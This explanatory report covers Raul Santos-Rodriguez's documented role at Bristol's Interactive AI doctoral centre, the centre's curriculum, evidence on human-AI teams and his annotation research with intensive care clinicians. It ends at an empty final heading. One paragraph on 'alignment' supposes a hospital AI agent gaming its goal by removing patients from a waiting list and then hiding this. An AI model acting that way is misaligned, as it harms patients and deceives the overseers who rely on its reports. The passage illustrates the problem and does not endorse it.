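# Raul Santos-Rodriguez and Bristol's doctoral centre in Interactive Artificial Intelligence

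## The centre, the people who run it and Santos-Rodriguez's documented part

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Interactive Artificial Intelligence (the Interactive AI centre) is a PhD programme at the University of Bristol. It trains researchers to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people can work with and correct. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body, funds the centre, and Peter Flach, Professor of Artificial Intelligence at Bristol, directs it. Raul Santos-Rodriguez, Professor of Data Science and Intelligent Systems, also at Bristol, is one of the academics associated with it. His part in running it is less clear because the public record is incomplete.

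A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) is a publicly funded programme that admits PhD students in yearly cohorts and trains them together before and during their research. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI, set out the model in a call for proposals (EPSRC, 2018). It asked for at least 50 students over five cohorts, with each student taking a four-year doctorate that included assessed coursework and an original research project. It also asked for students to learn from one another across year groups, and for employers to take part in the research and training.

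The AI centres applied under a separate call but have similar terms. UKRI's *Centres for Doctoral Training* requires centres with Bristol's form of title to provide at least 50 four-year studentships and training in responsible innovation. A studentship covers a student's fees, living allowance and project costs. The grant pays for only some of the studentships, and the university has to guarantee the rest. Money from outside UKRI must cover at least the equivalent of ten students' fees and living allowances.

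UKRI announced the Bristol centre on 21 February 2019 as one of 16 AI centres sharing £100 million. EPSRC had already awarded Bristol nine other centres that month, more than any other university. According to the University of Bristol's *University awarded an additional Centre for Doctoral Training in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), 23 partners had agreed to contribute about £3 million in cash and in kind, among them Facebook, Microsoft Research, EDF Energy and the mapping agency Ordnance Survey. Across all 16 centres, UKRI reports a further £78 million from partners and £23 million from the universities, for about 1,000 students over eight years.

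The first cohort was due to start in September 2019. Recruitment ran until 2023, and Flach (2023), in *FUNDED PHD OPPORTUNITY*, was still advertising places that June for a September start. According to the University of Bristol's *About the Centre*, the last cohort will graduate in July 2027, so the centre has closed to applicants but still has students. New applicants go to its successor, the UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Practice-Oriented Artificial Intelligence (PrO-AI), which Bristol launched in 2024.

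The centre repeatedly uses the terms "human-in-the-loop AI" and "responsible AI" when describing its purpose. The first means systems designed so that people can guide them, correct them or make decisions with them while the systems are learning or in use. The second is the centre's label for attention to transparency, explainability, accountability, fairness, trustworthiness and privacy.

### Santos-Rodriguez's posts

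Santos-Rodriguez took his master's degree and doctorate at Carlos III University in Madrid. Before coming to Bristol, he worked in industry and at the universities of Valencia and Carlos III, according to a biography from HDR UK, the national health data institute (*Raul Santos-Rodriguez*). He was a lecturer at Bristol by March 2015, when Tijl added him to the staff list of the university's Data Science Lab (Tijl 2015, *Raul Santos-Rodriguez*). He was a senior lecturer by November 2020, when he won a Turing AI Fellowship (a personal research award), and a professor by April 2024.

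His University of Bristol staff profile, *Professor Raul Santos-Rodriguez*, lists his fields as data science, machine learning and AI, with applications to signal processing. He singles out applications in healthcare, remote sensing and music information retrieval (the automatic analysis of music). His recent work in remote sensing includes estimating greenhouse gas emissions from satellite data.

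Santos-Rodriguez co-directs the Bristol Digital Futures Institute with Daniel Neyland, a social scientist in the university's business school, according to the University of Bristol's *BDFI Operations team*. The institute supports research across faculties and has its own manager, technical staff and computing facilities. It does not run the Interactive AI centre, though his title could easily be mistaken for a role there. The appointment looks fairly recent, since the university listed only his professorship among his current positions in April 2024.

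### Who directs and manages the centre

The project lead on a training grant often has the title of director. According to UKRI's *Roles in funding applications*, the project lead is responsible for a grant's intellectual leadership and overall management, and is UKRI's main contact. The University of Glasgow's *A short guide to Governance and management of large bids* adds that the director is ultimately accountable to UKRI for meeting the grant's requirements.

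A director therefore has the final say within the university over a centre's aims and how it pursues them, subject to oversight by UKRI. UKRI appoints a project officer, who must have a place on the centre's management or steering group and receive its minutes. It can also review a centre near its midpoint, then ask for an action plan or adjust its funding.

Every dated source names Flach as the Bristol centre's leader or director. The university announced in February 2019 that he would lead it. Three of the centre's students called him the CDT director in *BIAS 22 Review Day 1* (University of Bristol, 2022), their report on its summer school. UKRI named him as leader in a list last updated in April 2024, and Bristol still listed him as director in July 2026. Santos-Rodriguez could have been director only between those dates, and nothing suggests that he was. A formal co-directorship is also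 unlikely, because UKRI named a single leader for each of its 16 centres.

Below the director, the evidence is thinner. The University of Bristol's *Interactive AI CDT Management Team*, as it stood in July 2026, consists of eight people:

| Member | Post in the centre |
|---|---|
| Peter Flach | Director |
| Paul Marshall | Deputy director |
| Oliver Ray | Research coordinator |
| Nirav Ajmeri | Academic liaison |
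| Zahraa Abdallah | Industry liaison |
| Edwin Simpson | Coordinator for equality, diversity and inclusion |
| Andrew Charlesworth | Responsible AI |
| James Cussens | Programme coordinator |

Santos-Rodriguez is not one of the eight team members. The University of Bristol's *Interactive AI People* says the team runs the centre day to day, including meeting its objectives and making sure students get the support they need. These eight are therefore the people with a recognised say in how the centre operated in its seventh year.

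Santos-Rodriguez is also not listed among the directors of the centre's taught courses, which Bristol calls units. The University of Bristol's *Interactive AI CDT Teaching Team* names Flach, Simpson, Charlesworth, Marshall and Ajmeri as unit directors, along with Miranda Mowbray, Daniel Schien and Jonathan Lawry, who are not on the management team. An academic could therefore direct a unit without helping to manage the centre. Santos-Rodriguez's absence from the list is slightly less conclusive because the list leaves it unclear who directs the research methods unit. The list also doesn't show who gave individual lectures.

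### Where his name does appear

Only one source, an informal one, places him in the centre's leading group. *Research Groups*, an overview of AI groups at Bristol, lists ten academics under the Interactive AI centre, with Santos-Rodriguez third, after Flach and Marshall. The other nine are the eight members of the management team and Martha Lewis. The list ends with "plus many PhD supervisors in participating schools", so whoever compiled it thought of the ten as more than supervisors.

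The compilers label the overview "work in progress", give no date for it and don't say what post anyone holds. It includes PrO-AI, which won its funding in October 2023, so this version must be later than that. Santos-Rodriguez and Lewis may once have sat on the management team and then left. The compilers may equally have grouped together the academics they regarded as closest to the centre. Santos-Rodriguez would fit that description even without a post, as a regular research partner of both Flach and Marshall. The University of Bristol records two prizes in 2021 that the three of them shared with other colleagues.

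His part in planning the successor is better documented. UKRI's panels met in April 2023 and invited 32 outline proposals for new AI centres to go forward to a full application, including Bristol's for PrO-AI. In its summary of that proposal, UKRI (2023) listed a team of 12, with Flach as principal investigator (now called project lead) and Santos-Rodriguez fourth. The team consisted of the ten academics from the informal list, plus Conor Houghton and Telmo Silva Filho. The bid succeeded, and PrO-AI became one of 12 centres that shared £117 million.

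An investigator is someone the university names on a grant application as helping to lead the work. Under UKRI's current rules, a project co-lead belongs to the leadership and management team and may take over from the project lead if necessary. A co-lead therefore has a say in the design of the whole programme, beyond the progress of any one student. UKRI's summary of the PrO-AI bid specifies a role only for Flach, so it does not establish that Santos-Rodriguez was formally a co-lead. It does show that Bristol put him forward in 2023 as one of a dozen people behind its next doctoral programme in AI, but it cannot show what he did in the existing one.

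The comparable document for the Interactive AI centre is Bristol's 2018 application. In its parallel call, EPSRC told applicants that the investigators on the form "should represent the core management team of the centre", and it generally expected no more than ten. Applicants were not to list supervisors on the form, and any money for investigators' time could not cover supervising individual research projects. If the call for AI centres had the same rule, Bristol's application would show whether the university planned from the start for Santos-Rodriguez to help manage the centre.

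Bristol's public statements from 2019 do not fill that gap. They name Flach as leader. The University of Bristol's *Professor Andrew Charlesworth to be part of new Centre for Doctoral Training* (2019) identifies Charlesworth, a law professor, as a member of the successful bid team, but it was a news item about him, and the university did not present it as a full list of the team.

None of the biographies of Santos-Rodriguez from 2020 onwards gives him a title in the centre. The earliest, the University of Bristol's *Exceptional Bristol researcher awarded Turing AI Fellowship to deliver world-class AI research*, describes him only as a senior lecturer and a new fellow. The HDR UK and Digital Futures Institute biographies and his staff profiles of April 2024 and November 2026 don't give him one either.

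The two staff profiles are the most informative of these because they have a section for current positions, and the later one lists his post at the Digital Futures Institute there. A directorship of the doctoral centre would probably appear in the same section. A smaller role on a management team might not, since academics often leave such duties out of a short biography.

Santos-Rodriguez was very probably never the centre's director, and no source documents him holding any other office there. His absence from the management page in 2026 does not show that he never held one, because the centre had stopped recruiting three years earlier and people may have joined or left the team since 2019.

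Santos-Rodriguez has supervised students of the Interactive AI centre, which did not require a seat on its management team. Supervision is a separate role, and it may matter most to a student. A supervisor advises on what the student investigates, which methods to use and when the thesis is ready. Supervising does not in itself bring a say over admissions, the taught programme or the centre's budget. EPSRC estimated that a centre of this size needs 20 to 40 supervisors.

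## What the centre taught and its case for keeping people in the loop

Students of the Interactive AI centre spent their first year, which Bristol calls the foundation year, on taught units and projects, and the next three on research. The University of Bristol's *Foundation Year* groups its contents under five headings: data-driven AI, knowledge-driven AI, human-AI interaction, responsible AI, and "Interactive AI in Context".

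### The foundation year

Data-driven AI systems learn patterns from examples. In Machine Learning Paradigms, students compared the main families of methods, from decision trees and linear models to deep learning, and learned why a practitioner needs more than one. Applied Data Science covered the work that supports a model, such as cleaning and combining data and anonymising it before sharing. In Uncertainty Modelling for Intelligent Systems, students studied ways of reasoning from uncertain, imprecise or vague information. When a system shows how uncertain its outputs are, users have a reason to check some more closely than others.

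Knowledge-driven AI starts from explicit facts and rules. In Computational Logic for Artificial Intelligence, students learned to write these as a program from which a computer draws conclusions. The computer matches a question against the rules, and when one line of reasoning fails, it goes back and tries another. A person can follow those steps and correct a faulty rule. Oliver Ray, the centre's research coordinator, told students that knowledge-based AI was the backbone of ethical models because people can interpret it and interact with it, as the student Oliver Deane reported in *January Research Skills Event Review*. But neural networks now dominate the field, and Steve Moyle, who applies logical methods to cyber security, feels that he is on the losing side, according to his biography in *The Bristol Interactive AI Summer School (BIAS) 2024* (2024), the University of Bristol's programme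 for the centre's summer school.

In Dialogue and Narrative, students worked on conversational systems. They started by splitting up and mining text, then moved on to analysing whole conversations, managing dialogue and modelling arguments and stories. *Interactive AI CDT Archive*, one student's collection of first-year coursework, includes a chatbot that had to keep up a fictional persona. The student devised a way to judge the replies from human feedback and used it to test three versions. The replies fitted the persona but didn't sound natural.

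Andrew Charlesworth, a legal scholar, and Miranda Mowbray, a computer scientist, led the Responsible AI unit. Students learned what fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and trustworthiness mean in AI, along with the related ethics, law and regulation. They examined case studies from the perspectives of industry, academia and government. Where possible, staff took these cases from earlier cohorts' PhD projects.

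The summer school also had a day on responsible AI. Emily Vosper, writing on the same student blog as Deane, described an exercise in which students tried to break a surrogate explainer, a simple model that approximates the decisions of a more complex one so that people can follow them. It divides cases into groups. The students moved the dividing lines until the groups mixed cases that the complex model had classified differently, and the explanation then matched the model less well. Vosper concluded that such a tool explains something only when people understand its properties and outputs well.

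The Interactive AI Team Project gave students practice in building for users. Teams of three to five worked on a real-world problem and learned participatory design, in which a system's future users help decide what it should do. They made low- and medium-fidelity prototypes, typically sketches or simple mock-ups that users can try before anyone writes the full software, so that a team can drop a bad idea early. Students also learned software engineering methods for AI pipelines (the steps from raw data to a usable result) and ways to evaluate an interactive application.

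The remaining units prepared students for research. In Research Methods, they presented topics from the literature and wrote a synopsis of their summer project. According to Deane, Flach advised starting from a hypothesis, choosing a measure that suits it and sticking with that measure when he spoke at the research skills event. He warned against running an evaluation to make a favoured method win.

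Students who already had a topic spent the Summer Project reviewing the literature, building a small working demonstration and assessing the feasibility, social impact and ethics of their planned thesis. They therefore had to consider possible harms while they could still change the plan. Undecided students could try two smaller projects with different supervisors and develop one into a thesis, an option the centre's partners had strongly recommended. A Winter School for all cohorts, partners and potential supervisors helped first-year students choose.

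Students could choose from more than 100 supervisors for their three research years, according to the University of Bristol's *Programme details*. They could also spend one to three months at another university or in an industrial laboratory.

### The view of AI behind the objectives

The University of Bristol lists nine objectives for the centre. Six are mostly about the programme itself: recruiting students, teaching them in cohorts, working with industry, encouraging entrepreneurship, spreading AI to small firms and building Bristol's expertise. The other three are about what AI should be like.

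One of them commits the centre to responsible innovation and names six criteria but does not define them. In ordinary use, transparency means that outsiders can find out how a system works and what data went into it, and explainability means that someone can give understandable reasons for a particular output. Accountability requires an identifiable person or organisation to answer for the results. A fair system does not treat some groups worse than others without good reason. A trustworthy system gives people good grounds to rely on it, and privacy limits what others can learn about a person.

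These criteria can conflict. Suppose a hospital uses a model to pick out patients who need an urgent scan, and the model misses 10 in every 100 who turn out to be seriously ill. That average could hide a rate of 8 in 100 among white patients and 25 in 100 among a small ethnic minority. To find the gap, an auditor has to link the model's results to patients' ethnicity, which a strict approach to privacy would keep out of the system. Leaving ethnicity out would not make the model fair, because an address or a first language can reveal much of the same information. The hospital could let a separate auditor hold the data and publish only group totals, but in a very small group even totals can identify people. Someone has to decide how much privacy to give up to be more certain that the model is fair.

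Another objective is to promote a human-in-the-loop approach, with technology design "for and with different groups of end users". A developer can design for users by studying their needs and then building what seems best. Designing with users also gives them a share in the decisions, which takes longer and may lead to a different product.

The centre also set out to train "AI ambassadors" who understand the strengths and limitations of AI well enough to contribute to public debate. Knowing the limitations should also help them tell people when AI is the wrong tool. The University of Bristol offered students training in public engagement.

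In a March 2019 statement published by the University of Bristol when the centre won its funding, Flach described voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa as the first productive examples of interactive AI and predicted many more. He argued that the interaction between people and intelligent machines had to be right for the systems to be "safe, fair, and intelligible". He again called this interaction critical in his June 2023 advertisement.

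His brief statement did not explain the connection, but it plausibly lies in how people use a system. Whether a system is intelligible depends on its user, since an explanation that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to a nurse. Safety depends partly on whether that user notices a mistake and can stop it. Fairness depends partly on how people act on the outputs, since staff may follow a risk score for some patients and overrule it for others. A good model is therefore not enough, but experiments are needed to establish whether adding a person makes a system safer or fairer.

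### What the successor changed

PrO-AI plans to admit five cohorts of ten students from 2024 to 2028. The University of Bristol says practice-oriented AI should give people a systematic way to build AI that does its job, just as software engineering gives programmers a systematic method. The university wants to train "AI generalists" who can work in several fields.

The new centre, the PrO-AI CDT, has kept the human-in-the-loop approach, all six responsible-AI criteria and the aim of training ambassadors, but it now wants those ambassadors to lead public debate as well as contribute to it. The earlier centre aimed for students to design and implement systems. Students at the new one should also be able to put a system into use and keep checking whether it solves the original problem. The new centre has also added guidance on using data, software and computing sustainably, with the goal of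 net zero emissions.

The people students design with have changed too. The old objective referred to different groups of end users, while the new one refers to "humans" in general and then concentrates on domain experts, who are specialists in the field where a system will be used. In a hospital, a doctor is a domain expert and a patient usually isn't. The new wording gives students less of a prompt to consult patients, though it does not exclude them.

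The first year is less like a master's course, with a single unit on foundations replacing most of the separate units. The University of Bristol's *Foundation Year information* includes the questions "Is autonomous AI ever a good idea?" and "Are full transparency and accountability achievable?" In the first year of the new programme, students read about a topic each week, heard a guest speaker and then met for a discussion that one of them chaired. They had to pass two essays of about 5,000 words.

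The timetable, the University of Bristol's *COMSM0152* (2024), provisionally lists Santos-Rodriguez for a February 2025 seminar on weak supervision, in which systems learn from incomplete or unreliable labels. It lists Mowbray for the seminar on fairness and, provisionally, for the one on privacy.

Students also do practice projects in groups from several cohorts. A partner supplies the problem, and the field changes each time. The PrO-AI CDT's *Foundation Year* explains that students work with domain experts to learn what the experts know, what they expect and what they would count as success.

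This redesign fits a complaint raised in July 2022, when representatives of all 16 earlier AI centres met. According to UKRI's notes of the discussion (UKRI, 2023), some students had treated the taught year as a top-up to their education rather than the start of a PhD. Some centres had responded by cutting taught modules and assessing activities such as journal clubs instead. UKRI did not name those centres, so it is unclear whether Bristol was one of them.

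In its 2023 proposal for PrO-AI, as UKRI summarised it, Bristol's bid team argued that the main challenge would be "deeper cooperation and alignment" between AI systems, AI practitioners and domain experts, even though fully autonomous systems were getting the headlines. Domain experts know the details of a case and what a system must do to be useful, robust and fair, while practitioners know what the technology can do. The team therefore wanted to train people who could connect the experts with the technology.

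In the bid, "alignment" means fitting a system to the knowledge and requirements of the people who need it. In AI safety, the word usually means making a highly capable system pursue the goals its developers intend. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to shorten its waiting list. If the developers think only about the length of the list while the doctors want to treat the sickest patients first, they have an alignment problem in the bid's sense, and talking to one another could solve it. But even if everyone agrees on the goal, the agent might learn to shorten the list by removing patients from it, and a more capable agent might also hide what it had done. Talking to doctors would help the developers specify the right goal, but would not ensure that the trained system pursued it.

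### Do people and AI do better together?

The largest recent test of human-in-the-loop systems had mixed results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined the findings of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They used AI agents to find and screen the papers and extract the results. Each paper had to report an experiment that measured how well people performed a task alone and with AI.

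People with AI did clearly better than people alone. The difference was 0.53 in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of -0.35. A 2024 analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found the same pattern.

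For example, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (*Perspectives on the Limits*) describes a 2024 trial in which fifty physicians worked through written cases.

Physicians who could consult a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians.

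Results varied a lot between experiments around this average. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work. This is only a correlation, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. The comparison with AI alone also uses just 171 of the 1,955 results, and the researchers themselves checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

A person in the loop is also supposed to catch the system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and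 from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers simulated the AI and chose its errors, so these figures do not predict error rates in a clinic, but they do show that even experts can fail to catch a system's errors.

The best reply is that most experiments give people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, participants had one session, no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten studies included such feedback. When participants received both feedback and explanations of the AI's outputs, people and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse.

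| Source | Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI against people alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI against the better of the two alone | -0.35 | -0.52 to -0.18 |
| Berger and colleagues | The same, with explanations and feedback | 0.30 | -0.18 to 0.48 |
| Berger and colleagues | The same, with explanations but no feedback | -0.31 | -0.48 to -0.11 |

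The reply is promising but unproven. The positive result comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others to test its effect. Prompt feedback is also hard to provide in many jobs. A radiologist, for example, may not learn for months that a scan showed an early cancer.

Both analyses support Flach's view that the interaction matters, but neither supports a general claim that a person makes an AI system more accurate. That claim may get weaker as AI improves, because the 2024 analysis found losses where the AI was better than the person and gains where the person was better. Other reasons to keep people involved include having someone who can answer for a decision, but a person who approves whatever the system suggests provides little control. According to the University of Bristol, a speaker at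 the centre's 2024 summer school asked how the human oversight that various rules require can be made meaningful.

### Whether the training worked

There appears to be no published evaluation of the Bristol centre's training. UKRI's notes from 2022 collect lessons from all 16 AI centres without assessing any centre individually. UKRI also monitors the newer centres through an annual survey, which includes questions on applications and recruitment but does not test what students have learned.

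Individual centres can be reviewed. In 2017, EPSRC published a mid-term review of an earlier generation of 115 centres, and fewer than half were rated "good", according to Times Higher Education's *UK research council ‘misleading’ on quality of doctoral training*. Another of the 16 AI centres, ART-AI at Bath, publishes annual reports on its students' placements and graduates' careers.

A useful evaluation could compare the centre's graduates with students who took an ordinary AI doctorate at Bristol. It could check whether the centre's graduates involved users earlier and tested their systems against both people alone and AI alone.

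## His own research on trustworthy AI: annotations and intensive care

While the Interactive AI centre was training its students, Santos-Rodriguez led a separate project on annotation, the information people attach to data so that a machine can learn from it. The simplest annotation is a label, such as a note that a scan shows a tumour or a song is classical. His Turing AI Fellowship, "Interactive Annotations in AI", ran from 1 January 2021 to 31 December 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *8032 EPSRC Turing AI Fellowship*.

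The fellowship had its own EPSRC grant, with Santos-Rodriguez as principal investigator. It was one of 15 awards to mid-career researchers, which the government backed with £20 million in total. The UK government's list of fellows, *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, gives his research areas as human-centric machine learning, annotations, labels, explainability and digital health. Under the terms of the scheme, the government also expected fellows to consider safety, ethics and responsibility at every stage of their research. These terms were separate from the six responsible-AI criteria that the Bristol centre adopted.

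### Why annotations matter

A model that learns from labelled examples treats the labels as correct, so mistakes in the labels can become mistakes in the model. When the University of Bristol announced the fellowship in November 2020, it said that people generally don't know how or when a set of annotations was collected, or what biases it contains. Santos-Rodriguez said in the announcement that we are increasingly surrounded by systems that rely on annotations "that are not traceable and whose quality is difficult to assess".

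Suppose doctors in a crowded intensive care unit tend to record patients as ready to leave a little too early. A model trained on those records would learn to recommend early discharge. It would also score well when tested on other records from the same unit, because the test labels would contain the same mistake. Unless someone had written down how the doctors made their judgements, the developers would be unlikely to find the cause.

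As well as finding bad labels, Santos-Rodriguez proposed that people and machines could interact through annotations, which he hoped would lead to "robust and trustworthy systems". People would give feedback that changed how a system behaved, and they would be able to measure the effect of their feedback. According to the university, clinicians currently have to adapt to AI systems. The project aimed to reverse this by creating tools with intensive care clinicians at University Hospitals Bristol and Weston.

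There is a strong case for recording where labels come from, because without that information a developer may be unable to tell a fault in the labels from one in the model. The hope that richer annotations will make systems trustworthy needs more evidence. A well-documented label can still be wrong, and someone who gives a system more feedback may also give it more mistakes. Even a model trained on perfect labels can fail, for example when a hospital starts to treat patients unlike those in the training data.

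### What the project promised and published

The university promised methods that would let data curators, who assemble datasets, report accurately how people had annotated them. The methods would also let AI practitioners, who build models from the data, evaluate the annotations automatically, and let end users give a system the feedback that helped it most.

*The Weak Supervision Landscape* (Poyiadzi, Bacaicoa-Barber and colleagues, 2022) is the paper most directly relevant to curators and practitioners. Santos-Rodriguez and Flach both worked on the paper, which had fellowship funding. It covers weak supervision, or learning from imperfect labels, and sets out nine questions for describing a labelled dataset, including how many people annotated the data, whether they could leave difficult cases blank and whether they could say how confident they were. A curator can use the questions to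 plan the labelling or to describe a finished dataset.

Two of the questions are about errors: whether some classes attract more of them than others, and whether some individual cases do. The answers matter because a practitioner who knows the pattern of errors can sometimes correct for it. Suppose annotators correctly label every patient who is ready to leave intensive care, but also mark 20% of the unready patients as ready. In a group where half the patients are ready, the labels will put the figure at 60%. Anyone who knows the error rate can work backwards:

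(0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50

Someone who has only the labels can't do this. A single error rate is also no longer enough if annotators make more mistakes on the difficult patients, which seems likely in a hospital.

Poyiadzi and colleagues proposed a way of classifying datasets but did not test it on annotators or practitioners. They left three tasks for later: matching each kind of dataset to suitable algorithms, developing a transparent process for documenting how people annotated the data, and strengthening the framework. The fellowship had promised curators something very like this documentation process, but it is unclear whether the project later produced it.

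The Universitat de València lists a 2024 paper by Santos-Rodriguez and others on a statistical test for label errors that are more common in some classes than in others. Such a test would help practitioners check a dataset before using it, but the list does not show whether the fellowship paid for the work. *An Interactive Human-Machine Learning Interface for Collecting and Learning from Complex Annotations* (Erskine, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface for end users, built with some fellowship money, where people add detail to labels and watch the model change. The team demonstrated it only on simple artificial data and reported no trial with users.

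### An illustration: three clinicians and one label

In an invented example, three clinicians judge whether a patient can leave intensive care, and two say yes and one says no. A curator could store the majority answer, "yes", as 1, or store the share who said yes, 2/3, which is a richer label because it also records the disagreement.

Developers often train a model by reducing its log loss, a penalty for predictions that don't fit the labels. If the label is y and the model predicts a probability p that the answer is yes, the penalty is:

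loss = −[y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

When the label is 1, the second part disappears and the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1. When the label is 2/3, the loss is lowest at a prediction of 2/3, and a very confident prediction gives a high loss.

| Model's prediction | Loss if the label is 1 | Loss if the label is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
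| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.54 |

The majority label therefore pushes the model towards certainty about a patient on whom the clinicians disagreed. The effect is weaker if the model sees many similar patients, because some of their votes will go the other way, but majority labels would still exaggerate the agreement. If each clinician independently had a two-thirds chance of saying yes, at least two of the three would say yes for about 74% of patients.

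The stored 2/3 is still only a share of opinions, which may be quite different from the probability that the patient will be safe on an ordinary ward. Three clinicians who were each two-thirds sure could produce the same number as two who were certain and one who disagreed. A curator could separate these cases by recording each person's confidence, which Poyiadzi and colleagues treat separately from the number of annotators. The number also doesn't show who said no or why, though the dissenter might have been the only one of the three who had just examined the patient.

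### What intensive care clinicians asked for

Discharge from intensive care was also a main topic of an interview study by Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues from the university and the local hospital trust. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three resident doctors and four nurses from the intensive care unit of a large teaching hospital in Bristol to learn how clinicians make decisions and what they would need from a decision support system, meaning software that offers them information or recommendations. The fellowship funded Santos-Rodriguez's part.

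The researchers recruited the seven by word of mouth, looking for a range of roles, and split them into two groups. The groups met online at the same time for about 35 minutes. Each saw descriptions of two example patients to help the discussion. The groups discussed current decisions for about the first 15 minutes and AI for the rest. Afterwards the researchers tagged passages in the transcripts by topic, compared their tags and grouped them into themes.

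The University of Bristol listed a preprint of the study in January 2026. The journal *JMIR Human Factors* accepted the study that October, by which time Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2026) had retitled it *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Transparent and Trustworthy Decision Support Systems*. The sample is the same seven people.

These clinicians wanted more than good measurements before discharging a patient. One nurse said that a blood pressure of 120/80 is normal for most people but quite abnormal for some groups of patients. Another was slower to discharge someone who had already come back to intensive care several times. A doctor said you have to stand at the end of the bed and look at the patient, because someone with delirium may need constant help to stay safe, which a computer record captures poorly. The clinicians also considered whether a suitable ward had a free bed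 and enough staff, especially at a weekend.

In the invented example, any of these could explain the one "no". If the clinician objected because no suitable bed was free that night, a model trained on that label might wrongly classify patients with similar readings as too ill to move.

The clinicians mostly wanted a system to give them evidence and leave the decision to them. One doctor was "really uncomfortable" with software recommending an action, and a nurse thought colleagues would accept a list of options more readily than an instruction. Another doctor suggested a flag showing which organ systems were holding a patient back, because clinicians already think through cases that way. The clinicians wanted a short summary, with more detail a click away, inside the software they already used. They also welcomed alerts about things they might have missed, such as an earlier infection.

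Some of these requests conflict. A short summary saves time on a busy ward round, but a clinician needs the detail to check whether the system is right. Clark and colleagues recommend explanations in layers, which would help only if clinicians had time to open the lower layers. One doctor also worried that if a system suggested three options, people would not think of a fourth.

### What interviews can show about trustworthiness

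Interviews are a good way to learn about the working practices a system would have to fit into. Few developers working only from hospital data would learn that staff delay discharges because of weekend staffing, or that they distrust a recommendation without an explanation. If several clinicians independently say the same information is missing, developers have good reason to look for it.

Seven people are too few to show how common any of these views is, and they all came from one hospital. Consultants, the most senior doctors, did not take part in the interviews, although some commented on the write-up. The sessions were short, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that meeting online may have limited the discussion.

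The main problem is that nobody in the study used a decision support system, and a larger sample would not solve it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish between trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. In a hospital, a system is trustworthy if staff have good reason to rely on it for a particular job. Trust is a clinician's belief that they can rely on it, and trusting behaviour is what the clinician does with its output. Interviews give evidence about beliefs and some clues about behaviour, but they cannot show that a system is trustworthy.

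People may also predict their own behaviour badly. One doctor in the Bristol study expected to notice a wrong suggestion and "respectfully ignore it", as the team already did with other advice. Yet in the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists gave far fewer correct ratings when they saw a wrong suggestion. Those radiologists were working alone on images, with no patient in front of them, so intensive care staff might do better. Finding out would require testing the staff with deliberately wrong suggestions.

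Watching people work can reveal habits that they forget to mention. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), researchers followed critical care teams on their morning rounds, took notes on the decisions and interviewed some of the clinicians afterwards. To judge whether a discharge model is trustworthy, researchers would also have to compare its predictions with what happened to patients after they left, and compare clinicians' decisions with and without the model.

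### The transparency tutorial

One doctor in the interviews said that a list of the factors supporting discharge would earn more trust than a verdict alone. But such a list can be convincing and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Before his fellowship began, Santos-Rodriguez taught a tutorial on this problem with Flach, Kacper Sokol and Alexander Hepburn at a European machine learning conference on 18 September 2020.

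They later described the teaching materials in a paper that the fellowship partly funded, Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency*. The tutorial was about surrogate explainers, the simple stand-in models that the centre's students tried to break at their summer school. Participants learned to build one for data in tables, in three steps:

1. They turned the data into terms a person could follow, for example by grouping exact ages into bands.
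2. They generated artificial cases, usually similar to the one they wanted to explain, and collected the complex model's prediction for each.
3. They fitted a simple model to those predictions and read the explanation from it.

Each step involves choices that can change the explanation. If an age band runs from 40 to 70 and the complex model makes very different predictions for patients aged 45 and 65, the explanation will hide the difference. If the artificial cases include combinations of readings that no real patient would have, the simple model may describe how the complex one handles those unrealistic cases. The organisers taught participants to test each part separately and then the whole explainer.

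Their main lesson was that an explainer must itself be trustworthy before it can justify trust in another model. Sokol and colleagues also warn that a ready-made explainer may work poorly for a particular problem. That warning is useful for the intensive care work because a clinician on a ward round has no time to check how the explanation was built, so the developers would have to check beforehand.

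The organisers also thought their teaching worked much better once they replaced static slides and programming exercises with interactive versions, some of which needed no coding, but they reported no measurements of learning.

### Public statements on AI risk and regulation

Santos-Rodriguez appears to have made no public statement on the wider risks of AI or on how governments should regulate it. When the Bristol Digital Futures Institute (BDFI) announced his appointment as co-director, it described him as rethinking AI's role in complex decisions, along with its accountability and transparency, but those are the institute's words. The intensive care paper he co-wrote notes that the EU's AI Act is helping to give people access to explanations of automated decisions, but takes no position on the law.

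## Doctoral research by centre students under his supervision

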